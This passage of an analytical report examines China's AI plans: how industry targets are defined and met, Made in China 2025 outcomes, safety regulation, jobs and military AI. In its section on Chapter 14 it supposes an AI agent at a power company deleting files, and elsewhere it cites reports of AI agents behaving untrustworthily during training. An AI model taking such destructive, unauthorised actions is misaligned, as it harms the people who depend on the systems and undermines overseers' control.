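| Chongqing, 2030 | 250 billion yuan | The core "intelligent economy", which has no published baseline |
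| Shanghai, 2030 | 4 trillion yuan | Output of all software and information services |
| Shanghai, 2027 | 300 billion yuan | Smart devices |

They add up to 4.55 trillion yuan, nearly four times the national figure, from only two of the 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland. Most of the total is ordinary software and internet business, which Shanghai would have without AI. The total also combines figures for different years, and it may count some of Shanghai's software twice, because that software ends up inside the city's smart devices. The 4 trillion measures output, while Shanghai's target for value added, for a broadly similar group of firms, is only 1.1 trillion.

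Chongqing's draft and final versions, which came out within three months of each other, show how much the size of a target depends on the definition used. The municipality produces about 2.4% of China's GDP. If every province set a target as large relative to its economy as Chongqing's final one, the total would be about 10.4 trillion yuan, which would imply an enormous national boom. Using the draft's target for the core AI industry, the total would be about 2.1 trillion yuan, which would imply a respectable expansion.

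Counts of companies have the same problem. China had more than 6,200 AI firms in 2025. Chongqing had 1.4% of them by the draft's count and about 6% by the final count.

Local targets can be added up when a ministry sets them together. LexisNexis' *Two Authorities Release Action Plan for Stabilizing Growth* (2025) reported that MIIT's earlier electronics plan called for five provinces to each earn more than 1 trillion yuan in electronics revenue in 2026. Their total would be at least 5 trillion yuan, about a quarter of the industry's revenue. AI has no equivalent yet. MIIT's manufacturing Opinions only call for officials to estimate the size of the AI industry and design indicators for its use, and Chongqing is waiting for national instructions before compiling its own statistics.

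## How earlier AI plans turned out

Changing definitions also make it hard to judge whether old targets were met. Two of the three deadlines in the State Council's 2017 AI plan have passed. The table follows *Full Translation*, the English version published by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017).

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
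| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and uses lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and uses at a world-leading level; China the "primary" centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The monetary targets imply that planners expected the core industry to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20% a year after that. Other goals are vaguer, such as making AI the main driving force of China's industrial upgrading by 2025. That goal is hard to reconcile with MIIT's own 30% figure for AI use among larger manufacturers.

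### How large is the AI industry?

By the ministry's count, China reached the core-industry goals years early. China Banking News reported that MIIT's Xiao Yaqing had announced, most likely in June 2022, that the industry was worth more than 400 billion yuan, the goal for 2025. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the industry above 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, which is more than the goal for 2030.

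Another common figure, 900 billion yuan, is often given the wrong date. China Electronics News cited MIIT for an industry of more than 900 billion yuan and 5,300 companies "as of September 2025". But TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives the 900 billion as the total for 2024 and dates only the company count to September. Someone probably applied the company count's date to both figures, which come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT.

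CAICT's breakdown for 2024 shows what officials count as the core AI industry. Applications brought in 566.5 billion yuan, and AI phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth. Infrastructure such as computing brought in 309.9 billion. Models and the software frameworks for building them, which most people would think of first, brought in 31.5 billion, or about 3.5% of the total. It isn't clear how much of a phone's price CAICT includes.

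Without applications, the industry was worth about 341 billion yuan in 2024, which is below the 2025 goal. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) put applications at 55% of the industry, so the rest would have been worth at least 540 billion yuan in 2025. That is well above the 2025 goal but only about half of the 2030 goal. China has passed the 2030 goal only if the core industry includes applications, including many phones and cars.

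Estimates for a single year also differ. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) put the core industry at 578.4 billion yuan that year. CAICT's later figures, with growth of 24% in 2024, imply about 730 billion for 2023. *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) reported the China Internet Network Information Center's figure of more than 700 billion for 2024, which is consistent with Yan's number and growth of about 21%. There seem to be at least two series, and combining the smaller one's figure for 2023 with the larger one's for 2024 would give growth of 57%, which neither series shows.

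Estimates for 2020, the plan's first deadline, varied even more. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected a Chinese AI market of $6.27 billion that year, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020). The Chinese research firm iResearch counted 158.5 billion yuan in *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022). CAICT counted $43.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021).

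| Year | Who counted | Billion yuan | The plan's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IDC and Inspur | About 43 | 150 |
| 2020 | iResearch | 158.5 | 150 |
| 2020 | CAICT | About 300 | 150 |
| 2024 | China Internet Network Information Center | Over 700 | 400, a year later |
| 2024 | CAICT | Over 900 | 400, a year later |
| 2025 | MIIT | Over 1,200 | 400 |

Depending on the count, China in 2020 had missed its goal by 70%, just met it or doubled it. The passage of the plan that sets the goals doesn't define the core industry, so officials were free to choose how to count it afterwards, and they chose a generous count.

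iResearch stated its definition, which covers computer vision, speech, machine learning, AI chips and a few similar technologies. By that count the planners forecast the size of the industry in 2020 very well. In January 2022 iResearch expected 486.9 billion yuan for 2025, also not far above the goal. If the planners had something like this narrower industry in mind, their forecast was good and the later claims of a triumph are mostly a change of definition.

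### The same ten trillion

The goals for related industries are larger and have attracted much less official comment. iResearch defined these industries as the other hardware, software and services that customers buy in order to use AI. It put them at 568.7 billion yuan in 2020, little more than half of the plan's goal of 1 trillion. Even with the core industry included, the total was about 727 billion, so by this count the goal was missed. For 2025, iResearch forecast 1.74 trillion, against a goal of 5 trillion.

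On 6 March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The 2017 plan gave the same figure nearly nine years earlier, though many readers will have taken it for a new and ambitious forecast.

The unchanged number is odd. The 2017 plan expected related industries to be ten times the size of the core industry in 2030. At that ratio, a core industry of 1.2 trillion yuan would already mean 12 trillion in related industries. Phones and cars that the planners would once have called related may now be counted as core. Zheng's staff may also have reused a familiar number, or he may have meant a different set of industries, which the brief report of his remarks doesn't define.

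It also doesn't include a figure for 2025, so nobody can tell how hard the goal is. If related industries had reached the planned 5 trillion yuan by 2025, they would need to grow by about 15% a year, which would be ordinary for a fast-growing industry. If they started from iResearch's figure of 1.74 trillion, they would need to grow by 42% a year, which would be extraordinary.

### World leadership by 2030

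China has already reached the plan's most famous goal, if that goal is to be a "major" centre of AI innovation rather than the "primary" one. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) named nine leading language models as of December 2025, and five were Chinese. CAICT is hardly a neutral judge, but it does concede that very large models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group had not produced a leap like the one OpenAI made with o1, its first reasoning model.

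The report also credits DeepSeek with the method developers use most for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in large models. That is better evidence of innovation than a place in a ranking, because other laboratories chose to adopt the method.

China is not yet the primary centre. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so American companies held the top three places (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they lead among models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these on 3 December.

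The 2030 goal also covers the use of AI, where the gap may be smaller. CAICT reports that ByteDance's cloud business was processing 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in October 2025, compared with 42 trillion at Google. Chinese firms therefore appear to operate AI on a comparable scale, though both numbers come from company representatives and may not cover the same services.

China's lag in computing hardware is the strongest reason to doubt that it will take the lead by 2030. According to CAICT, the American company xAI had 230,000 Nvidia chips in one cluster and was building another with 550,000. MIIT's plan of September 2026 calls for Chinese clusters of 100,000 or more chips. Four years is enough time to close a gap of a few months in models, but doing so with less computing power will be hard unless Chinese developers keep finding more efficient methods.

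The plan described its earlier stages in milder language that is difficult to test. It expected the industry's competitiveness to enter the "first echelon internationally" by 2020. In January 2026, an analysis in China Electronics News by a research group at CCID, a think tank under MIIT, placed China's overall strength in the world's first tier. The wording is so loose that officials could have made the same claim in 2020. However, according to the same analysis, most companies selling AI applications depend on one-off projects or policy subsidies, which one would not expect of a fully competitive industry.

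### Did the 2017 plan cause the growth?

The 2017 plan may be another case of planners following companies. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that Chinese technology firms were investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets. But Triolo and Goodrich expected the state's effort to reach far beyond the leading firms, so the plan may have mattered more for smaller companies, universities and local governments.

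The plan's three stages list "big data intelligence", swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and several other fields, but not generative AI, the technology that later made AI famous. The closest passage is in the research tasks, which call for models built around understanding natural language. Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only a month before the plan came out, so including generative AI would have taken remarkable foresight.

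Private analysts writing more than four years later did little better. In January 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, iResearch already knew of very large models from Alibaba, Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It warned that these models cost too much to train, were hard to interpret and might suit only a few industries, and that many customers could manage with small models. It expected computer vision to remain the largest part of the market.

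If MIIT's announcement does date from June 2022, generative AI can't explain why China reached 400 billion yuan early, but it probably explains some of the later growth. Infrastructure revenue rose by 54% in 2024, while applications grew by only 13%, and training and running large models takes a lot of computing. If so, the planners were right about the industry's size partly because of a technology they hadn't planned for.

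The plan may still have had an effect. If it led to more engineers being trained in 2018, for example, it might have helped DeepSeek in 2024, even if nobody in 2018 knew what those engineers would build. But industry totals can't show whether it did, because there is no China without the plan to compare them with. The research closest to such a comparison is about manufacturing.

### Made in China 2025

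Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, didn't originally cover AI as a sector, but it is still a useful test because it came with precise targets and its final deadline has passed. An advisory body published more than 250 of these targets in a technical roadmap known as the Green Book. The government called the roadmap non-binding, though senior officials endorsed it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) compared the main targets with results and found that China had broadly met its goals in only about half of the sectors. Congress created the commission to study the security risks of trade with China, which gives it some reason to emphasise Chinese success.

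| Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 3 million Chinese-made electric and hybrid vehicles | 3.5 million in 2021 | Yes |
| 80% of the home market for these vehicles | About 91% in 2024 | Yes |
| 50% of the home market for chips by 2020 | 16.6% | No |
| 80% of the home market for computer-controlled machine tools by 2025 | About 33% | No |
| 70% of the home market for robots by 2025 | 52% | No |
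| 40% of train makers' sales from abroad by 2025 | 16% | No |

The figure of "about half" depends on how one groups the targets. The commission counts medicines and medical devices together as a success because Chinese companies beat their goals for new drugs. But hospitals were supposed to buy 70% of their high-value devices from Chinese suppliers, and the share for medical imaging equipment was 26% in 2024. Counting devices as a separate sector would add one more failure.

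Some successes also owe little to Made in China 2025. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015, and its wind turbine makers had more than 95% of the home market that year. Electric vehicles are stronger evidence of state influence. Officials subsidised both makers and buyers, and from 2015 to 2019 a car needed a Chinese-made battery to qualify for the subsidies. BYD sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2024. But support for the sector began as early as 2007, so even here the plan continued an older policy.

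The missed chip target is the most relevant one for AI. The deadline was 2020 and sweeping American export controls began in 2022, so they can't be the main reason for the miss. The commission points to the cost of entry and to knowledge that a few foreign firms guard closely. State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, but it didn't overcome these barriers quickly. Chinese firms did raise their share of the world's capacity for older kinds of logic chips from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

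This pattern suggests that a Chinese plan is a better guide to results in fields where newcomers can enter cheaply and no foreign company has a long lead. Many AI applications fit that description, but advanced AI chips don't. Yet the state has committed the most money to chips, so heavy spending is good evidence of a priority but weaker evidence that China will meet the target.

Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, from May 2025, also found mixed results. Rhodium measured China's dependence on imports and on foreign companies, its competitiveness and its technological leadership. Newer Chinese firms had taken market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector, but in most sectors they still trailed foreign competitors in worldwide revenue, market share and the most advanced technology.

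The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American companies, commissioned the assessment. Rhodium surveyed and interviewed the Chamber's members in China, who know these markets well but also have grievances about them. The Chamber summarized the results in *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*, writing that outcomes "tracked the original ambitions to a striking degree". That is more sweeping than Rhodium's findings, which include China's continued dependence on foreign aircraft, high-end machine tools and the most advanced chips.

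Rhodium's figures show that officials acted on Made in China 2025. State investment through government funds grew more than fivefold from 2015 to 2020, and innovation tax breaks grew by nearly 29% a year from 2018 to 2022. Rhodium also found great waste, as local governments duplicated one another's projects, and noted that productivity growth across the economy had stalled. It ties the industrial gains directly to the plan, but comparing before and after can't separate the plan's effects from those of everything else that happened in those ten years.

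The aims also changed. MERICS observed that the plan began mainly as a way to keep China's growth from stalling at a middle-income level, and that self-reliance and security became more important later. A sector could therefore fall short of the 2015 aims and still satisfy leaders in 2025, or the reverse.

### Studies with a comparison group

Guangwei Li and Lee Branstetter tried to isolate the effect of Made in China 2025 by comparing 1,657 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2011 to 2018. They treated companies that named the plan in their annual reports as a broad group of participants, and those that also reported government money connected with it as a narrower group. SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* summarises the results.

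The method compares how much each group changed. Suppose participants filed 11 patents a year before the plan and 12 after it, while other firms filed 7 and then 8. Both groups gained one patent a year, so the plan made no visible difference. Comparing only the later figures, 12 and 8, would make the plan look effective.

Li and Branstetter found that participants were larger and more productive than other firms, but that most of the difference already existed before 2015. Afterwards, participants received somewhat more subsidies for innovation, though not more subsidies in total, and spent a larger share of their sales on research. Li and Branstetter found little statistically significant improvement in patents or, according to their column on the study, in productivity.

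Two limits of the study probably make the plan look weaker than it was. The study ends three years after the launch, and research can take longer than that to pay off. The line between the groups is also imprecise, because a firm could benefit from the plan without mentioning it, or mention it only to please officials. Still, the result seriously weakens the case for treating a rise in subsidised research as proof that a policy is working.

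A second study, *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?* (Cen, Fos and Jiang, 2025), looked for effects abroad. It identified the sectors that China's five-year plans of 2001, 2006, 2011 and 2016 singled out for support, and used American census data to follow the same industries in the United States. Over the five years after a plan named a sector, the American industry's output fell by 3.6%, employment by 5.1% and investment by 6.1%, while the rate of factory closures rose by 1.0%.

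In an earlier paper, *A Race to Lead* (2022), Cen and colleagues found that American industries were not unusually weak before Chinese plans named them. Share prices and job advertisements also gave no sign that investors or companies expected trouble. This makes it less likely that planners simply chose industries in which American firms were already weakening, and more likely that the plans had a real effect. But planners could still have picked industries in which Chinese firms were about to expand anyway, and American investors might have overlooked that.

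The two studies seem to disagree about whether Chinese plans work because they measure different things. SCCEI's *Race to Lead*, a summary of the earlier paper, reports a surge of new Chinese firms in the sectors that five-year plans targeted. More factories can push down prices and hurt American competitors even if no Chinese company becomes more productive. Rhodium's account of rapid but wasteful expansion fits both results.

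For AI, the evidence suggests that naming a sector in a plan predicts more firms and more capacity fairly well, but predicts better firms poorly. Both studies mainly cover physical goods, and the last five-year plan that Cen and colleagues examined came out a year before the 2017 AI plan, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for software.

### When results leave the plan behind

Solar power shows how badly a plan can underestimate a technology. According to Jeremy Wallace's figures in the DigiChina collection, the solar capacity China added each year grew almost sixfold during the 14th five-year plan, from 55 gigawatts in 2021 to 88 in 2022, 216 in 2023, 278 in 2024 and 315 in 2025. Wallace wrote that events had "eclipsed" the plan, and he hoped the same would happen to the cautious new one.

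China had a separate national goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, which it reached in July 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A forecast of demand for panels, copper or power lines based on that goal would have been wrong by years.

The state still mattered to the outcome. Cheap loans and support for buyers helped Chinese manufacturers grow large enough to cut their costs, and they can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. The plans indicated reasonably well what the government would support, but they were a very poor guide to how much growth would follow.

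AI models and services could exceed their targets, as solar power did, since their costs have also been falling fast. China's results in advanced chips have so far been far below the target. Readers who took the targets as forecasts would have been misled in both cases.

| Goal | Result | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry over 150 billion yuan by 2020 | Between about 43 and 300 billion | Three definitions of the industry |
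| Core AI industry over 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 | Over 1.2 trillion in 2025, by MIIT's count | A wide definition that takes in phones and cars; strong demand for computing |
| AI-related industries over 1 trillion by 2020 | 569 billion, by iResearch's count | Too much optimism, or a narrower count than planners intended |
| AI-related industries over 10 trillion by 2030 | The NDRC still forecasts over 10 trillion | Unknown without a figure for 2025 |
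| World leadership in AI by 2030 | Ahead in downloadable models; some months behind the best American ones | Limited access to advanced chips; four years remain |
| 50% of the home market for chips by 2020 | 16.6% | High cost of entry and closely guarded foreign knowledge |
| 80% of the home market for electric and hybrid vehicles | About 91% in 2024 | Long support for both makers and buyers |
| 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 | Reached in July 2024 | A cautious goal and rapidly falling costs |

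## What the plans say about AI risk, jobs and control

Most targets in China's AI plans are for growth in the industry, in computing power, and in the number of devices and agents in use. The Outline covers the harm AI might do mainly in half a page of Chapter 14. It sets no numerical target for AI safety, so readers have to judge this part by its wording and by what officials have done since March.

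Under Chapter 14, officials will crack down on data abuse, breaches of privacy and deepfakes (fake images, video or audio that seem real). The chapter doesn't mention AI systems that escape human control or help somebody build a weapon. Those dangers would have to come under its general promise to manage AI risk.

### The tools in Chapter 14

The Outline would strengthen two existing requirements, algorithm registration and security assessment. A company registers by filing a description of its algorithm with the internet regulator. For the assessment, it examines its service for risks and reports the results. Under the 2023 measures for generative AI, both duties apply to public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot open to everyone is normally covered, but even a very capable model is exempt if a company uses it only in its own laboratory.

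The Outline calls for "full-lifecycle" risk management, in EUCLERA's translation. Officials and companies would follow a system from its training data through testing and release to daily use. The same sentence calls for security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. If an AI agent at a power company started deleting files, monitoring should reveal the fault, a warning should reach other companies that use the agent, and somebody should be able to switch it off. The Outline doesn't define an AI emergency or name anyone with the power to order a shutdown.

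It also leaves open who would pay for the damage. Chapter 14 would only "explore" how to divide rights and liabilities among developers, operators and users.

### Three meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In these documents it can refer to machine failure, misuse by people, threats to the Party's rule, or foreign suppliers cutting off chips. Counting how often the word appears would therefore show very little about how worried officials are about any one of these.

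| Meaning of *anquan* | Who acts on it | Numbers or deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure or loss of human control | MIIT, through standards, monitoring and research | None in the Outline |
| Misuse and data abuse | The internet regulator and police, under existing law | Companies already have legal duties |
| Political and social stability | The Party, police and internet regulator | Binding content limits in Chongqing's plan |

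Political stability has the strongest institutions behind it. Chapter 51 puts political security "at the top of the agenda" for national security, and defines it as protecting state power, the political system and ideology. Chapter 52 continues the Qinglang ("clean and bright") campaigns against online rumours, bullying and other content. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts noted in the DigiChina collection that these campaigns began in 2016, so the authorities have ten years of experience running them.

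The two binding limits in the Chongqing municipal government's AI plan also concern content. The national standard sets the same limits, and its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The list includes discrimination and breaches of privacy too, so a company that meets the limits also prevents some ordinary misuse.

Work on technical failure is newer and has less backing. On 26 August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of MIIT, said the ministry would monitor AI security risks, share information about them, and expand and use a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, Xinhua reported. A company that found a way to trick a factory robot could report the flaw there so that other users could fix it before an attacker found it. Xin also promised continued research on value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people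 actually want), detecting deepfakes and protecting models from attack. He gave no budget or deadline. The ministry is also testing ethics reviews in several cities, and China has drawn up nearly 200 important AI standards, though not all of them concern safety.

Chongqing's plan lists "value alignment" with robustness and explainability, and covers harmful content separately. This suggests a more technical meaning, though the term could in principle mean alignment with the Party's values. The plan also proposes exploring limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents. It calls for a safety "circuit breaker" and "one-click control" in a sentence about defending networks, so these may be meant mainly for cyberattacks rather than for shutting down a runaway AI.

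### AI in the hands of the police

The government also wants to use AI to keep order. Chapter 13 of the Outline calls for using AI in "security governance", from early warning to command decisions, and Box 10 lists public security and managing cyberspace among its uses.

Chongqing's plan is much more specific. It calls for a platform that shows police the state of public order, automatic patrols for abnormal events, software that checks evidence, and risk analysis of "key persons". Chinese police have used that label for former prisoners and drug users, but also for people who repeatedly petition the government. AI would also help to process petitions and settle disputes, so it could make it easier for a resident to complain about a demolished house, or it could be used to rate that resident as a risk.

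One item on the list could restrain the police by using AI to supervise how officers handle cases. Software that flags missing evidence might protect a suspect. However, the plan's chapter on safe AI focuses on companies, criminals and technical faults, and sets no separate limits on police use.

Some local legislators are considering firmer limits on official algorithms. According to Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a Xinhua magazine, a draft regulation in Hangzhou would require officials to disclose the basic logic and main parameters of algorithms that assist public decisions, and to keep a record of the whole process. A draft in Jiangsu province would give people affected by an algorithm's decision in public administration, healthcare, finance or justice a right to an explanation they can understand. It is unclear how far either rule would apply to policing.

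### Sandboxes and triggers

Chapter 5 of the Outline proposes exploring two ways of regulating new industries, trigger-based and sandbox regulation. In the DigiChina collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang described them as opposites. With trigger-based regulation, the state lets companies go ahead and steps in when a concrete risk appears. With sandbox regulation, the state has to act first, because existing law blocks the product.

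Driverless taxis need a regulatory sandbox because traffic law is written for human drivers, who hold licences, pay fines and carry insurance. A car without a driver can't legally take passengers until the rules change. Chinese regulators therefore approved trials in marked zones and gradually wrote rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Zhang credits this approach with much of China's speed in deploying robotaxis. She counted commercial services in only six American cities, far fewer than in China.

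Driver-assistance systems, which leave a person at the wheel, are closer to the trigger model. Carmakers sold them widely with few special restrictions. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver took over from the system. The next month MIIT told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do.

The obvious drawback of the trigger model is that somebody may have to be hurt before the state acts. Zhang points out that sudden interventions also scare investors, as they did in China's earlier crackdown on technology companies. The model also works badly for some dangers. Regulators can learn from a car crash and write a better rule, but they might not get a second chance after a disaster caused by a very powerful AI system.

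Zhang's claim that China has also regulated generative AI permissively is only partly convincing. As DigiChina noted in August 2023, the government had drafted, heavily revised and brought into force its rules on generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Officials evidently didn't wait for a trigger before acting on the risk of political content.

The driverless-car rules are moving from local trials into national law. Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026) reported that legislators began reviewing the draft on 25 August. A new chapter sets conditions for autonomous vehicles on public roads and covers traffic violations and insurance. In March, the Outline had called for legislation on intelligent driving, so officials acted on this promise within six months.

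### The AI law that keeps speeding up

Progress on a general AI law has been much slower. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. According to the legal guide Chambers, China later turned away from a stand-alone law and towards promoting AI's "healthy development" within the existing legal system.

In 2026 the official language on AI legislation became firmer again. In March Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). On 11 May the State Council published its legislative plan for the year. In the preface, translated by the National Law Review, it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It told the bodies concerned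 to get on with research and drafting, but would schedule a review only "as circumstances warrant", a phrase that Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes in Chinese.

The NDRC then promised three times to speed up AI legislation, without giving a date for it. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, the deputy director who speaks for it on AI, said that the government would accelerate legislation and keep AI under human control, Yicai reported. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised faster work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to the technology site ITHome. On 3 November Wang spoke of "basic, comprehensive" legislation, together with safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin pointed out the next day that China still had no national AI law.

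China's legislature can move quickly. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the legislature ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. An AI law is harder to agree on because it has to settle who is liable for harm and who owns training data, and powerful companies and ministries have a stake in the answers.

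Some Chinese scholars think the delay is sensible. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should regulate one field at a time and write a unified law once officials understand the technology and its uses better. He argued that a law covering everything now might contain little but general principles. But he wanted the state to move algorithm registration and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law within about three to five years. That would matter because the only penalties ministry rules can create are warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

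Local governments are filling part of the gap. Liaowang found AI regulations under way in Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces and in cities including Guangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Hangzhou. The drafts in Nanjing and Hangzhou would give a legal basis to sandboxes, which are limited trials of products whose risks are uncertain. But a city can't set national rules on who is responsible when an AI system injures someone.

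### Jobs to create and jobs to protect

The Outline expresses concern about employment more openly than about AI accidents. Its first chapter acknowledges "considerable pressure" on jobs and incomes. Chapter 41 calls for a response to the effects of "emerging technologies such as AI", and Box 18 adds a survey mechanism to track those effects, retraining for people who have to change jobs, and other support. Yet Chapter 13 calls for strengthening AI's potential to create jobs.

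Officials try to reconcile the two by using robots for work that people avoid. Under Box 10, robots would go to industries with labour shortages or dangerous conditions. The NDRC likewise plans to start with dangerous and dirty work. A robot that inspects a mine tunnel, for example, may save a life by doing a task that few miners would miss. In July, Wang said that AI should also create new jobs and improve existing ones, Yicai reported.

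This is a reasonable order for introducing robots, but it hardly addresses software. Box 10 also promotes AI agents in finance, business services and software. Jobs in these fields are neither dangerous nor dirty, and many university graduates want them. Local plans use machines for much more than hazardous work. Chongqing's plan promotes driverless street sweepers and shops without staff, and calls for a system to predict unemployment. The last sentence of its chapter on keeping AI safe and controllable promises a mechanism to deal with AI's effects on jobs. This placement suggests that officials regard mass unemployment partly as a threat to stability.

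Draft regulations in Nanjing and Hangzhou would go further than the Outline. According to Liaowang, both would make labour departments monitor AI's effects on employment. Hangzhou's also aims to prevent companies from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs or for avoiding their duties to workers. Dong Yulan, an official in the city's planning commission, said the clauses were meant to signal that technical progress can't come at workers' expense. A court would still have to distinguish a pretext from a real reorganisation, such as one in which software takes over half the work of an accounts department.

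No national plan specifies how many jobs AI should create or may replace. The new survey could supply these figures if the government publishes the results.

### Is safety gaining ground, or giving way to growth?

The best evidence that safety is gaining ground is the difference between the new local drafts and the first AI regulations, which Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted in 2022. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told the magazine Liaowang that the early rules were mainly meant to help the industry get started. The new drafts still have "promotion" in their titles, but they contain more specific duties on training data, content and explaining decisions. Liaowang also linked the need for human control to recent reports of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training, a concern about the technology itself rather than political content. MIIT, whose main task is to develop industry, now promises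 research on alignment.

The case that growth comes first rests on which measures have deadlines. AI Plus has adoption goals for 2027 and 2030, while the AI law and the vulnerability database have no deadline. In DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa noted that Beijing, like Washington, favours open-source AI despite the safety risks. Zhi wants stronger safety rules, but he told Legal Daily that the law should emphasise encouraging innovation. The NDRC, which has made most of this year's promises about the law, also coordinates AI Plus.

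*Anquan* covers both political control and protection against technical failure, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one thing. Officials don't put growth ahead of political control, since companies must satisfy the content rules before offering a chatbot to the public. Protection against technical failure is getting more attention, but officials have not yet shown that they would give up much growth for it.

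The AI law would be a good test of whether safety in the technical sense has gained real force. It will have done so if the law lets a regulator stop a model because of what it can do, not only because of what it might output, and covers models that companies use internally. A law that mostly repeats the existing content rules and adds support for industry would suggest that it has not. MIIT could provide earlier evidence by setting deadlines for companies to fix the flaws listed in its database. For jobs, the test is whether any city slows its robotaxi rollout because taxi drivers are losing income.

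## What the plans say, and leave out, about military AI

Chapters 55 and 56 of the Chinese government's Outline cover the armed forces in about three pages in English, and give no figures or budget for AI. They call for "intelligent" forces and an "intelligent military system" but never use the ordinary Chinese term for AI, so a search for "AI" would miss the plan's main passages on military AI.

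### Intelligentised warfare

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains the three stages into which Chinese leaders divide military modernisation. Mechanisation gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, modern machinery. Informatisation links people and machines through networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI and other new technologies. In intelligentised warfare, AI and autonomous systems help to find targets, make decisions and fight. The stages overlap, and the Outline calls for progress on all three at once.

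Suppose a patrol aircraft spots an unknown ship. In an informatised force, the report reaches headquarters at once, but officers still have to compare it with satellite pictures and decide what to do. In an intelligentised force, software would combine the data, estimate what the ship is and propose a response, perhaps sending drones that coordinate their own movements. The PLA wants to use AI in this way to find and strike the weak points of an enemy's whole military system, such as its command posts and communication links.

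Under Chapter 55, the military would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent forces and of ways to counter an enemy's, and make better use of its networks and data. Xi Jinping used similar language at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He called for the military to "gradually" establish an intelligent system, which doesn't suggest a near deadline. But he repeated the goal to the Party's top leaders four months after the Outline, so it is probably more than filler.

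### What changed from the 14th plan

The 14th plan also had two chapters on the armed forces. The table compares their wording, in CSET's translation, with the new text.

| Subject | 14th plan (2021 to 2025) | 15th plan (2026 to 2030) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent forces | Intelligent weapons and equipment | Unmanned, intelligent forces, ways to counter them, and an intelligent military system |
| AI by name | One of seven fields listed for joint military and civilian planning | Not named; the text has "emerging domains" |
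| Moving technology | Research results go in both directions | A better channel for bringing advanced civilian technology into the military |
| Managing the military | Reform of military administration | A separate section on management, budgets, purchasing and oversight |

The term "AI" disappeared from the military chapters just as AI's military uses became more prominent in them, so counting mentions of the term would wrongly suggest that the emphasis on those uses had declined.

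EUCLERA's translation also weakens the wording of the third row. The Chinese text, in Sinocism's bilingual edition of the March draft, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, uses the term "green channel", which means a fast track past the usual obstacles. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang compared the last three plans and found that this channel and the references to unmanned, intelligent warfare were new under Xi.

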